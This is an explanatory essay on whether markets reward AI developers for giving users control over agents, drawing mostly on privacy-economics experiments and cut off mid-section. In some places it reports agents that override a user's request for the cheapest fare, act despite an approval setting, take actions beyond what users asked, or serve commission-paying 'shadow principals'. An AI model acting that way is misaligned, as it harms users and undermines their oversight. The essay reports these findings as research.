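# Will market competition reward AI developers for preserving user control over agents?

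## What is user control over an AI agent, and how could a market reward it?

An artificial intelligence (AI) agent is a system that takes actions for a user, such as buying a ticket, sending a message or changing a file. A chatbot may run on the same language model, but it returns text and waits for the next question. *Trustworthy agents in practice*, published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes an agent as a model that plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, repeating this loop until it finishes the task or needs the user.

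User control is the user's power to decide what an agent may know, what it may do, whose interests it serves, and when to stop it or quit using it. How much of that power a user gets is largely a design choice. Some agents pause before every step, while others run a whole job unsupervised. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out in *Designing Loyalty* that it matters a good deal whether the developer, the company deploying the agent, or the user decides how independently the agent works. Whether developers earn anything by leaving that choice to users depends as much on markets as on software.

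Suppose a traveller in Denver has a Thursday meeting in Chicago. The meeting moves to Friday, and the traveller asks an agent with access to their mail, calendar and payment card to rebook the trip. The agent finds the old booking in the inbox, checks the calendar for the new time, searches for flights, pays for one, moves the hotel booking by a night and writes to the client with the new arrival time.

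In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 US adults about delegating 45 tasks to an AI agent and found that they were more willing to delegate travel and communication than health or professional work. Many respondents wrote that they wanted the agent to do much of the work while they kept oversight or the final say.

### The four parts of user control

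**Control over data** covers what the agent reads, remembers, infers and passes on. The agent needs only the booking confirmation email to rebook the flight, but it usually gets access to the whole inbox. Genasci Smith and colleagues warn that an agent can piece together a user's health, financial distress or immigration status from data gathered for unrelated tasks. The inbox also holds other people's messages, so a traveller who grants access exposes colleagues and relatives who haven't consented. Economists call this side effect a data externality.

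User control also extends to what data the developer keeps. OpenAI launched its ChatGPT agent with the assurance that "you're always in control". Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* noted that training on users' data was on by default for ordinary consumers but off by default for enterprise customers. Sellers can also learn about users through their agents. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop on behalf of a described consumer, and found that the seller's side could work out the most the buyer would pay, almost dollar for dollar, from the conversation alone.

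**Control over actions** starts before the agent acts and continues after it has finished. Beforehand, the user sets permissions. In Anthropic's example, the agent may always read the calendar but must ask before sending an invitation. During the task, the user may get approval prompts, which are requests for permission to take a particular action, and may be able to step in. *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (2025) distinguishes interruption, where the user pauses or stops the agent, from takeover, where the user continues the work themselves. Stopping the agent partway through a task can leave the user worse off. If the traveller presses stop after the agent has cancelled Thursday's seat but before it has bought Friday's, and the agent stops immediately, the traveller has no flight.

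Developers do not offer even the basic version in every agent. Of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), 20 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and agents that operate a web browser gave users few chances to intervene midway through a task. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) wanted more than a record of the permissions granted. They also cared whether an action matched their intention, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out later what had happened.

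**Control over whose interests the agent serves** is harder to picture because there is no button for it. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes the user as a principal, the person an agent is supposed to act for, and warns of "shadow principals", such as model providers, platforms and advertisers, whose aims may also shape what the agent does. For example, an agent might move the traveller to a more expensive hotel that pays its developer a commission, without mentioning the cheaper, better-reviewed one nearby.

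An agent can fail the user here without anyone profiting from it. In *Et Tu, Brute?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a fixed list of options and the mail and profiles of 32 invented users. Given identical requests, eight of the models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users. In one run the user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. With no personal data, the model returned a $91 economy ticket. With access to the inbox, it found three emails about finance and recommended a $601 business-class seat, though nobody had told it to consider wealth. That recommendation overrode the user's request, which is a clearer failure than a price gap alone. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that a price gap does not by itself prove harm, and a rich traveller who had simply asked for a flight might welcome the better seat.

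**Control over leaving** means being able to withdraw an agent's access, stop using the service and take one's information to another. After a year of trips, the agent has stored the traveller's preferred seat, the client's address and how the employer wants expenses filed. If the traveller can't transfer these details, a replacement agent will have to learn them again. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warns that people using closed systems may find it hard to move their data, preferences or agent "memory" elsewhere.

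### Control on paper and meaningful control

User control is meaningful when it changes what the agent does. A setting or prompt gives control only on paper if users do not understand it, do not use it, or cannot rely on it. When Priyanshu and colleagues blocked the models' access to financial attributes in the flight experiment, the fare gap between rich and poor users, which had ranged from $92 to $198, nearly vanished. Blocking employment details instead did not reliably help, so a traveller who hid their job title could have used a privacy control without benefiting. For one model, blocking those details widened the gap in insurance recommendations by 40%, because the model relied more on the remaining signals.

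A permission setting does not always do what its label suggests. For *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, apparently because an automated reviewer had approved the action. A draft does little harm, but the user could not turn the reviewer off except by blocking the tool.

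In other cases the software works, but the person supervising it fails to stop the agent from overreaching. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately. Another wrote rules in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but that group blocked about 20 percentage points less of the overreach. Most of their rules said "ask", and participants had themselves approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. No real money or mail was at stake, which may have made people careless. Approval fatigue, the habit of approving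 prompts without reading them, is also a familiar problem outside the laboratory, and it grows with the number of prompts.

More approval prompts do not necessarily give users more control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had stopped checking every step and started watching for trouble. That is plausible, though the company is describing its own product, and programmers are better placed than most people to notice when an agent is going wrong.

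A single well-chosen approval can also replace many smaller ones. Claude Code has a mode in which the agent presents its whole plan for the user to edit before carrying it out. For the traveller, the plan might fit on one screen: a Friday morning flight under $250, the same hotel, and a message to the client. Approving that plan gives the traveller more control than approving a dozen separate requests to open a web page.

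### How a market could reward control

A developer who builds all this can benefit financially in four ways. Customers may accept a higher price, new customers may come, existing customers may stay, or the developer may avoid the losses that follow a scandal. Avoided losses are easy to overlook because they never appear as revenue. In a September 2026 story that Michael and Roesner cite, the Guardian reported that Meta's Muse gave out a user's home address without permission. A developer who prevents such an incident keeps customers who might have left and avoids the fines and repair costs that might have followed.

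None of these rewards is automatic. Bennett, Fingleton and colleagues, writing from the UK's Office of Fair Trading, argued in *What Does Behavioral Economics Mean for Competition Policy?* (2010) that consumers drive competition only when they can access information about what is on offer, assess it, and act on it. Adding that users must care about control in the first place gives four conditions for a market to reward it: users must value control, see how much of it a product gives them, compare products on it, and be able to switch.

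Economists measure the value of a protection in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most a person would pay for a protection they don't have, such as an extra monthly fee for an agent that reads only travel mail. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take to give up a protection they already have, such as the discount that would persuade the same person to let the agent read the whole inbox. The two figures can differ widely for the same protection. Researchers can estimate either one from stated preferences, which are what people say they would do, or from revealed preferences, which are what people choose.

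So far, most of the evidence on agents comes from what people say they want, and it is mixed. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew survey in which a majority of US adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In their own data, though, privacy concern did not predict how much of a task people wanted to automate after adjustment for other factors, including trust in the agent and expected savings.

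Users can easily see whether a stop button works, but it is close to impossible for them to see whether an agent is loyal. The traveller with the $601 ticket reaches Chicago on time and may never learn about the $91 one. Whose interests an agent serves is often a credence quality, meaning one that buyers cannot check even after using the product. When buyers cannot tell good quality from bad, a seller of the good kind struggles to charge for it, because a careless rival can make the same promise. George Akerlof's 1970 article on the market for "lemons", which UK regulators list in *Sources of demand-side problems* (2017), explains this problem.

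Anthropic concedes that the industry has no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agents resist malicious instructions hidden in emails or web pages, or how reliably they flag their own uncertainty. Each company tests its own systems by its own methods. Permission settings are almost as hard to compare. In Michael and Roesner's walkthrough, Claude's permissions applied to individual tools, while the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, once switched on, covered every tool in the session.

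How easily a user can move to another provider depends on switching costs, meaning the time, money, data or habits the user would lose by moving. In Paul Klemperer's 1987 model, also on the regulators' list, firms compete hard for customers at first and then have monopoly power over the ones they have attached. If agents follow that pattern, generous controls in the early years are weak evidence of generous controls later. Switching costs also make loyalty, one of the four rewards, harder to interpret. A developer whose customers cannot easily leave will keep them whether or not it respects their wishes, so loyalty counts as a reward for control only when switching is easy.

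### Why privacy is the usual comparison, and what people expect

Large technology companies have been building agents into browsers and consumer apps only since early 2025, so there is little market history to go on. Privacy has a long market history, and researchers have spent more than two decades studying what people will pay for it, when they stop using a product over it, and why they so often do less to protect it than their stated concern would suggest (the "privacy paradox"). It is also the closest comparison, because control over data is one part of control over an agent, and in both cases the product tends to improve as the user gives up more control.

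Smartphones offer a precedent, which Genasci Smith and colleagues recount. The early iPhone and Android systems left users' data largely open to app developers. Apple and Google limited what apps could take and gave users direct control only after several years, multiple scandals and an intervention by the US Federal Trade Commission.

People who expect competition to strengthen user control start by arguing that nobody will give a payment card and inbox access to something that might be working for someone else. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* says that no one will trust an agent that doesn't have their best interests at heart. The CMA calls trust "a competitive asset" and expects businesses that invest early in oversight to gain an advantage and avoid costly remediation. Bennett and colleagues take seriously the possibility that newcomers can also win customers by advertising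 that they don't exploit them. Agents might also make markets more open. Stocker and Lehr suggest that a buying agent with access to the right information could spot better offers and help its user switch platforms.

Those who expect user control to erode point first to data and distribution. Privacy International argues that firms will be tempted to reduce the friction data controls create, because an assistant becomes more useful the more it can read. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (2025) argues that today's platform companies are likely to shape the agent market, since they already have users, data and infrastructure, and can buy or obstruct challengers. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that protections will become harder to introduce as business models "consolidate around their absence".

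This camp can also cite a theory from Bennett and colleagues about how competition keeps even a well-meaning firm from changing its practices. Suppose one travel agent is free and earns commissions from hotels, while a rival refuses commissions and charges a subscription. Inattentive travellers see only the fee and stay with the free agent. Attentive travellers stay too, because they can check the hotel themselves and use a service that the inattentive ones are paying for. The rival loses both groups, so no developer gains by being the first to give up commissions.

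## Will people pay to protect their data?

The travel agent that refuses hotel commissions has to charge a subscription instead, so it needs travellers who will pay for protection. Economists have tested a similar choice by letting people buy batteries, DVDs and cinema tickets either from a shop that asks for less data or handles it better, or from a cheaper one. The share of buyers who paid for better protection ranged from 7% in one experiment to nearly half in another. Much of that variation comes from how clearly shoppers could see what they were paying for.

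### When the more private shop costs more

In *The Effect of Online Privacy Information on Purchasing Behavior* (2007), Tsai, Egelman and colleagues brought people from Pittsburgh into a laboratory to buy a pack of batteries and a vibrator, each costing about $15, with their own credit cards. Participants received $45 and kept what they did not spend. A search engine listed real merchants, with the cheapest first and those with better privacy policies further down at higher prices. One group saw only the list. Another also saw up to four green boxes beside a merchant's name, rating its privacy policy. A third saw the same boxes but read that they rated the site's accessibility for people with poor eyesight, which hardly any shopper had named as a reason to choose a shop.

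People who saw the privacy ratings paid about 4% more on average than people who saw the plain list, or $0.59 more for the batteries and $0.62 more for the vibrator. The accessibility boxes made no detectable difference, so shoppers were responding to the privacy information rather than to the boxes themselves. Without ratings, more than 80% of battery buyers took the cheapest offer. INFORMS later published the experiment in a journal. Its press release, *Online Consumers Willing to Pay Premium for Net Privacy* (2011), reports that 47.4% of those who saw privacy ratings bought their batteries from a top-rated site, compared with 5.6% of those who saw none. For the vibrator, the shares were 33.3% and 0%.

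These averages come from 48 complete sets of purchases. Tsai and colleagues deliberately screened out people who saw little or no privacy risk in online shopping, which raises the measured premium, but two other features of the design lower it. Six participants refused to buy the vibrator at all, and the average price doesn't reflect those refusals, though some of the six may simply have been embarrassed. The fourth merchant on the list also charged only about $0.75 more than the first, so a shopper who would have paid $5 for privacy looked the same as one who would have paid $1. Tsai and colleagues say they were not trying to quantify the premium.

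Without the ratings, the willingness to pay almost disappears. Beresford, Kübler and Preibusch (2010), in *Unwillingness to pay for privacy*, offered 225 Berlin students a DVD from either of two branches of the same retailer, with the order forms side by side. Both branches asked for a name, postal address and email address. One also asked for date of birth and monthly income, and the other for year of birth and favourite colour. When the branch that asked about income was €1 cheaper, 39 of the 42 buyers chose it.

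That result alone might only show that students valued their privacy at less than a euro. But when both branches charged the same price, 15 buyers still chose the one that asked about income, while 17 chose the other. Of those 15, 13 were dissatisfied with the branch's privacy practices and the other two gave no clear verdict. Across the experiment, 95% of participants said they were interested in protecting their personal information. The equal-price comparison involves only 32 purchases, and nobody checked whether the stated incomes were true. Beresford and colleagues judged all but one of the answers plausible, but a student could have protected their real income without paying more by inventing a false one.

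*Study on monetising privacy* (Jentzsch, Preibusch and Harasser, 2012), written for ENISA, the EU's network security agency, reports an experiment in which 443 Berlin students could buy up to two cinema tickets from two sellers on one website. Anyone who entered false details lost their payment. In some sessions, only one seller required a mobile phone number. At equal prices, the other seller sold 83% of the tickets. When it charged €0.50 more, on a ticket of about €7, its share fell to 31%.

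In other sessions, both sellers collected the same details, but one would use the buyer's email address for advertising. The more private seller sold 62% of the tickets at equal prices and 13% when its tickets cost €0.50 more. But when the two sellers were identical, the one in the same position also sold 62%, perhaps because of where it appeared on the screen. Promising not to send marketing emails therefore did not measurably increase sales, even at equal prices.

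The study's executive summary puts the share of participants who paid a premium for privacy at 13% to 83%. The upper figure is a mistake, since the buyers behind the 83% paid nothing extra. In *Privacy economics*, a post on the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, Preibusch called privacy-friendliness "a win-win for online retailers and their customers". The data on phone numbers support this when prices are equal. But a seller that collected phone numbers and gave customers fifty cents back took more than two thirds of the market, and the discount would be worthwhile whenever a phone number was worth more than fifty cents to the seller.

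Jentzsch and colleagues also opened their ticket site to the public. About 2,300 people visited, but only ten bought a ticket. With so few sales, the researchers had to count everyone who had picked a seller and typed in their details, including students invited by email. Of the 29 people who saw equal prices, 90% picked the seller that asked for less personal data. Of the 67 who saw that seller charge €0.50 more, 42% picked it. The price difference shifted choices in the same direction as in the laboratory, but most of these people never bought a ticket.

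Purchase experiments have the advantage of using real money, but the amounts are small and the setting is unusually tidy. Students have less money than most adults, which probably makes them more sensitive to price. On the other hand, privacy is easier to notice when two unfamiliar sellers appear side by side and differ only in data and price than it is on any real shopping site. Choices about paying half a euro once are also weak evidence of whether people would pay a monthly fee.

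### Paying for privacy and being paid to give it up

In all these experiments, the buyer has to give something up to get protection. In *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Acquisti, John and Loewenstein (2013) tested both whether people would pay for privacy and whether they would give it up for money. Their assistants stood outside two clothing shops in a Pittsburgh mall and offered women a gift card for completing a short survey, and 349 took part. One card held $10 and did not link the shopper's name to her purchases. The other held $12, but the researchers could see what she bought.

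Among women given the anonymous $10 card, 52.1% kept it when offered the $12 one instead, giving up $2 to stay anonymous. Among women given the $12 card, only 9.7% swapped it for the anonymous one. Both bins of cards were within arm's reach, so swapping took little effort.

Both groups could end up with either $10 and anonymity or $12 and a record. If shoppers had a settled view of what their anonymity was worth, they would have picked the same card whichever one they held first, and with random assignment the two percentages should have been about equal. Inattention does not explain the gap, since 95.7% chose the anonymous card in a check where it was also worth more. Two further groups chose a card without being given one first. The anonymous card was picked by 42.2% when the sheet described it first and 26.7% when it came second, though chance could more easily explain this difference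 than the earlier gap.

Before *What Is Privacy Worth?*, Grossklags and Acquisti (2007) had compared what people would pay to protect information with what they would accept to sell it, in *When 25 Cents is too much*. Later, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans for *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?* and found a far larger gap. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to maintain data privacy but would demand $80 to allow access to the same data. The second figure is sixteen times the first, whereas for ordinary goods it is often about twice as large.

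The best-supported explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to losing something than to gaining it. The woman with the anonymous card would lose her anonymity by switching, while the woman with the $12 card would lose $2. Standard economics allows for some gap, because a richer person might spend more on privacy, but with $2 at stake that effect should be trivial.

Loss aversion also applies to coffee mugs, so something else must make the gap for data so wide. One reason may be that people can look up what a mug costs but rarely see a price for their personal data, even though companies trade it constantly. They also seldom know what harm a disclosure would cause or when, so they rely on cues from the situation. The marketing scholar Shane Frederick suggested to Acquisti and colleagues that the answers are also partly protests. In his view, someone who demands a huge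 sum is signalling that their dignity is not for sale, and someone who offers very little is rejecting the idea that they should have to buy privacy. If he is right, neither amount is a price at which the person would actually trade.

Surveys widen the gap between what people say they would pay to protect their data and what they would demand to give it up. Winegar and Sunstein's respondents did not actually have to pay $5 for privacy or turn down $80 for their data. Income limits what people can promise to pay but not what they can demand, so hypothetical questions leave more room to exaggerate demands. Winegar and Sunstein conclude that policymakers should give little or no attention to either measure unless someone first corrects respondents' biases and lack of information.

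A company can use this gap, because whoever sets the default determines which of the two figures applies. If a service collects data from the start and sells protection as an extra, its customers are in the position of the women with the $12 card, and few will pay. If it instead protects data by default and offers a small discount for access, about half may refuse, and the same customers would then seem to care a great deal about their data.

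### Which data, and against what harm

Older estimates of what people would pay for privacy vary so much that an average would mean little. Acquisti and colleagues review estimates, ranging from a few cents to slightly more than $30, of what US consumers would pay to avoid telemarketers. In another estimate, protection against errors, improper access and secondary use of data on websites was worth between $30.49 and $44.62. That estimate came from conjoint analysis, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers infer the value of each feature from their choices. The method is useful for comparing features, but it presents privacy as one of a handful of things to consider, which few real purchases do. In a further survey, most respondents said they were concerned about privacy, but only 47% would pay anything for stronger rights over their data.

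*Comparing Hypothetical and Realistic Privacy Valuations* (Tan, Sharif and colleagues, 2018) addresses the difficulty of using hypothetical situations to measure how much people actually value privacy. A respondent who imagines an app reading their messages doesn't then have to use the app or go without it.

The type of data also matters. Winegar and Sunstein's respondents demanded significantly more money when reminded that the data included health information than when the question mentioned demographic information. In the cinema experiment, buyers could pay fifty cents to avoid either giving their phone number or receiving marketing emails, and the share who paid was more than twice as large for the phone number. Prince and Wallsten (2020), in *How Much is Privacy Worth Around the World and Across Platforms?*, looked for differences between countries, platforms and kinds of data, which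 a single price for "privacy" would not show. A company that wants to charge for protection has to know which data its customers are worried about.

People can also want to protect the same fact for different reasons. Lin's *Valuing Intrinsic and Instrumental Preferences for Privacy* separates an intrinsic preference, which is a dislike of being known, from an instrumental one, which is a wish to avoid what others will do with the knowledge. If an insurer offers a discount for installing a tracker, a reckless driver has an instrumental reason to refuse, since the tracker would raise the premium. A careful driver has no such reason but may still not want the insurer to know where the car is at night. The saying that people with nothing to hide have nothing to fear makes sense only if every reason for wanting privacy is instrumental.

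The distinction affects what a developer can charge. Instrumental protection is worth roughly the loss it prevents, so a developer whose agent stops a hotel from learning a user's budget can cite the money saved. Intrinsic protection has no comparable measure of value, and the developer has to find the people who happen to want it. If some customers withhold data on principle and others because it would count against them, the developer also cannot safely assume that those who refuse to share have something to hide.

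### An experiment with AI personalisation

In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to separate people's concern about losing money from their dislike of exposure, and found higher bids for protection than most earlier studies had. They recruited 610 people online to shop on a simulated website. Each participant could take a standard basket of products worth 20 coins or let an AI system put together a personalised one worth 35 coins, with 50 coins equal to a dollar. The AI needed three facts about the shopper, which might leak to another seller's pricing algorithm. If they did, the algorithm would charge the shopper 30 coins more for a later purchase.

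The researchers varied two things. The first was the type of harm. One group shared demographic data (gender, age and income range), and another shared measurements of how they felt about risk, waiting and generosity. A neutral group also shared the demographic data, but a lottery rather than a leak decided who paid the same 30 coins. Any difference between the neutral group and the other two must therefore come from something about the leak other than its cost.

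The second was how much participants knew about the chance of the surcharge. Half learned that the chance was exactly 30%, and the rest learned only that it was between 10% and 50%. At 30%, the AI basket was worth an average of 26 coins (35 minus 9), compared with 20 for the standard basket. At 50%, both baskets were worth 20. So a participant who cared only about average winnings had no reason to avoid the AI in either case.

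When people knew the exact odds, about half used the AI, whether the threat was a leak or a lottery. When the odds were vague, the threat of a leak put people off. In the neutral group, which faced the lottery, 56% used the AI, compared with 42% of those sharing preferences and 34% of those sharing demographic data. The last two figures are too close to show that demographic data worried people more. Vague odds alone did not put people off, since the neutral group used the AI about as much with vague odds as with exact ones.

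Erlei and colleagues suggest that people who don't know the risk assume something close to the worst. At 50% the AI no longer offers a financial advantage, so even a slight dislike of exposure is enough to make people turn it down. Participants in the leak groups reported feeling more betrayed than those in the lottery group. Earlier studies, by contrast, sometimes found that people valued their data less when they didn't know what would happen to it, so the result needs repeating.

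The experiment then measured willingness to pay by letting participants bid for a label before a second round with a new platform. The label would reveal which AI systems were safe and so remove the risk entirely. The computer drew a random price between 0 and 30 coins, and anyone who had bid at least that much got the label and paid the drawn price instead of their bid. Bidding low didn't reduce the price and could lose them the label, so the best strategy was to bid what the label was worth to them.

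Protection was worth at most 15 coins, the gap between the two baskets. People who had avoided the AI in the first round bid 13.6 coins on average. People who had used it should have bid less, since the risk had not stopped them, but they bid 17.7. With known odds of 30%, an AI user who cared only about money should have bid 9 coins, but the average was 17.3.

Erlei and colleagues read this as strong demand for certainty about privacy, and they suggest that credible outside verification could pay for itself. There are two reasons to be more cautious. People in the lottery group bid about as much to avoid the lottery as people in the leak groups bid to avoid a data leak, so most of the bid looks like insurance against a surcharge. Bids were also capped at 30, which put the "correct" bid of 15 in the middle of the range. People who are unsure often choose a number near the middle of a scale,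 so careless bidding would have produced much the same average as careful bidding.

The sums were also small, with 17.7 coins worth about 35 cents. Erlei and colleagues list other features of the design that probably raised the bids. The label was perfectly reliable, the loss would follow within minutes, and anyone could work out its size. Outside the experiment, a privacy label may be wrong, and a data leak may cause harm years later or not at all.

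The clearest sign that people put a price on privacy itself came when participants learned whether their data had leaked and could revise their bids. Those whose preference data had leaked raised their bids by 3.65 coins, and those whose demographic data had leaked raised theirs by 2.86. People who had lost the lottery barely changed theirs. This suggests that the experience of exposure, apart from its financial cost, added roughly six or seven cents to bids, though the statistical evidence is borderline.

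The adoption figures may matter more to a developer than the bids. Leaving people to guess at the risk cut their use of the AI well below the neutral group's. In the second round, people who obtained the label used the AI in 80% of cases, compared with 43% for those without it. Some of that gap must come from existing differences between people who wanted the label and people who didn't. Even so, a company that can show its service is safe might gain more from extra customers than from a privacy surcharge.

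### Facebook and Instagram without adverts

Laboratory experiments involving a few cents don't show whether people would pay a monthly fee to limit how a service with millions of users uses their data. Meta introduced such a fee in Europe in November 2023, when it asked Facebook and Instagram users either to consent to personalised advertising or to pay for a version without adverts. According to *Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler "pay or consent" in the UK?*, a legal commentary, the European Commission found internal Meta documents from 2023 that predicted uptake of less than 1%.

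Meta's forecast is weaker evidence than a count of subscribers, and the Commission cited it to argue that Meta knew, or should have known, that an overwhelming majority of users would pick the free version. Still, few companies have more data on how their users behave, and Meta made the forecast for its own planning.

The subscription also bundles privacy with the removal of adverts. Some people would pay only to avoid adverts, so the number of subscribers can overstate demand for privacy. It can also understate that demand, because users have to enter payment details, commit to a recurring charge and pay for something that was free the day before. Someone who has used Facebook for fifteen years may also think the company already has all the data that matters, and see little point in paying to protect it now.

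How a company presents the choice also matters. In November 2024 Meta added a free option with less personalised adverts to its screens in the EU. The European Commission ruled in April 2025 that the original version, from 2023, had broken the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, which has campaigned against the scheme, objects that the new free option came late in the sequence, in unclear and slanted language that encouraged users to think the later steps did not matter. If BEUC is right, low uptake of the free option would reflect Meta's design as much as its users' wishes.

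Meta's UK subscription will test whether a lower price persuades more people to pay. After talks with the British data protection regulator, Meta set the price at close to half that in the EU, without the free middle option. According to the commentary on the UK scheme, few people are likely to subscribe even at the lower price.

### What a typical consumer will pay

Set side by side, the prices that people actually faced were low, and most people still declined to pay them.

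| Protection | Extra cost | Share who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram without adverts (*Why is Meta offering cheaper and simpler "pay or consent" in the UK?*) | Monthly fee | Under 1% (Meta's own forecast) |
| Keeping income and exact birth date from a DVD shop (Beresford and colleagues) | €1 | 7% of buyers |
| An anonymous gift card in place of a named one (Acquisti and colleagues) | $2 out of $12 | 10% of shoppers |
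| No marketing emails from a ticket seller (Jentzsch and colleagues) | €0.50 on about €7 | 13% of tickets |
| Keeping a mobile number from a ticket seller (Jentzsch and colleagues) | €0.50 on about €7 | 31% of tickets |
| Batteries from a shop with a visible top privacy rating (INFORMS) | 3% to 5% of the price | 47% of privacy-concerned buyers |

The purchases suggest that a typical consumer will pay between nothing and a few per cent extra for privacy on a small item, and will pay the upper end only when the difference in privacy is shown next to the price. In every row of the table, fewer than half of the buyers paid extra for privacy. For a monthly service, the median of $5 in Winegar and Sunstein's survey is better treated as a ceiling than as an estimate, because respondents didn't have to pay it and Meta expected almost nobody to buy the paid version of its own service.

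A more concerned minority, somewhere between a tenth and a third of buyers, paid a premium of roughly 7% to 17% when they could see exactly what it bought them. Those shares come from one-off purchases and small samples, and the higher one depends on a protection people find easy to picture, such as not being phoned. How many of these buyers would keep paying every month is much less certain. A few per cent seems a reasonable guess, given the gap between the cinema-ticket result and Meta's forecast, but none of these experiments measured it.

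A minority of that size can support a paid option without changing the product for everyone else. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users, 50 of whom would pay $5 a month to keep their data out of its advertising business. If the developer offers protection as an option, it collects $250 a month and keeps earning from the other 950 users' data. If it gives up advertising and charges everyone $5, it collects the same $250 but loses the other 950 users. On these numbers, the developer earns more by selling privacy as an option than by building it in for everyone. That changes only if protection attracts or keeps enough users to replace the lost advertising revenue.

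## Why do people say they care about privacy and act as if they did not?

The Berlin students in the DVD experiment said they cared about protecting their data, but nearly all the buyers disclosed their income when it saved them a euro. The cause of this privacy paradox matters to developers because it affects demand for stronger controls. If people have weighed the exchange and are content with it, such controls will win few customers. If they want protection but cannot tell who offers it, or give up before they find it, there is unmet demand.

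### How the paradox got its name

*E-privacy in 2nd Generation E-Commerce* (Spiekermann, Grossklags and Berendt, 2001) describes an early demonstration. In December 2000, volunteers in Berlin, nearly all of them students, shopped online for a camera or a winter jacket, using their own money and with a one-in-ten chance of 60% off. An animated, talking bot called Luci offered to ask them 56 questions and recommend products. Some questions were useful, such as how strong a zoom they wanted, but others had little to do with the sale, such as how photogenic or conceited they were. In a pilot study, people judged about a third of the questions not really legitimate. Shoppers could decline any question by clicking a "no answer" button.

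Before shopping, participants filled in a questionnaire about privacy and signed a privacy statement. More than half signed a version saying that their data would go to an anonymous entity for unknown uses. The 171 shoppers in the analysis then answered about 86% of Luci's questions. The response rate of those with the strongest privacy concerns, whom the researchers called "privacy fundamentalists", was only ten percentage points lower than that of the least concerned. The harsher privacy statement had no detectable effect on how many questions shoppers answered.

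Luci had also invited shoppers to leave their home address, without giving a reason and with a button to skip the request. Attitudes did predict behaviour here, with 64% of the least concerned group leaving an address, compared with 26% of the fundamentalists. Even 26% is oddly high for the most worried group, since they got nothing in return. But stated concern lost most of its predictive power only after shoppers began the conversation, which was helping them choose a camera.

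In 2006 Barnes described the paradox as a generational difference between worried adults and teenagers who "freely give up personal information". That account has not held up well. A 2014 University of Sydney page, *Young people are the most likely to take action to protect their privacy on social networking sites*, reports that young people were more likely than older people to protect their privacy, even after the researchers controlled for education.

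The term "privacy paradox" caught on through a 2007 article by Norberg, Horne and Horne, which compared what people said they would disclose with what they did disclose. Holland, in *Privacy Paradox 2.0*, stresses that such comparisons concern specific items of information. Norberg and Horne (2007), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior*, describe people who object to providing information and then provide the same information for no apparent benefit. That behavior is harder to explain away than a mismatch between general worry about privacy and one purchase.

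### Pizza, wallets and encryption at MIT

The best-known experiment on the paradox began in 2014, when the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) offered its undergraduates bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (*The Digital Privacy Paradox*, 2018) built three randomised tests into the sign-up process, and more than 3,000 students took part. The students also answered a survey about privacy, so the researchers could compare their stated preferences with their choices.

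In one test, Athey and colleagues asked students for their closest friends' email addresses and offered half of them pizza in return. They treated a student who supplied only invalid addresses as protecting their friends. Without pizza, 5.3% of students did so, compared with 2.5% with pizza. The paper describes this as a 54% decrease, but the pizza changed the behaviour of only about three students in a hundred, and about 95% did not protect their friends even without it. The pizza had no less effect on students who had expressed above-median concern about privacy.

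Another test concerned the digital wallet each student needed to hold the bitcoin. The wallets differed in how much they exposed payments to the public, the company running the wallet and the government. The researchers shuffled the order in which the wallets appeared.

| Who the wallet best kept out | Share choosing it when listed first | Share choosing it when listed lower |
|---|---|---|
| The public | 78% | 65% |
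| The company running the wallet | 29% | 15% |
| The government | 12% | 8% |

Reading down a short list takes seconds, and a wallet's position on it does not change what the wallet reveals. Half the students read extra information about the trade-offs. Among them, the share choosing the wallet that best hid payments from the public fell by 8 percentage points when it wasn't listed first, compared with 18 points among the other students. But when the wallet that best kept data from the company was listed first, the extra information halved the share who picked it, from 38% to 19%. Perhaps the text made exposure to the public seem more urgent. The version of *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* published in *MIS Quarterly* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026) concludes that more information does not make people less likely to go against their stated preferences, although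 it did change which wallet they chose.

In the last test, some students read a reassuring passage about email encryption software, which had no bearing on who could see their bitcoin payments. The share who avoided government surveillance fell from 88% to 85%, and the share who avoided exposure to the public fell from 2.3% to 1.2%. Neither drop is statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so this is the weakest of the three findings, although people often cite all three together.

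Athey told Stanford News (2017) that people generally seem unwilling to take even very small actions to preserve their privacy. The wallet test supports that, but it also suggests that many people object more to the effort than to the private option itself. When the wallet that best hid payments from the public was listed first, more than three quarters of students chose it.

### A trade people are happy with

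The simplest explanation is that people dislike giving up privacy but know what they are giving up and think the service is worth it. *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (Solove, 2021) cites a study by Strahilevitz and Kugler in which people rated the intrusiveness of Gmail's automated email scanning at an average of 7.63 out of 10. Only about 35% would pay anything for a version without scanning, and the median amount among those who would was $15 a year.

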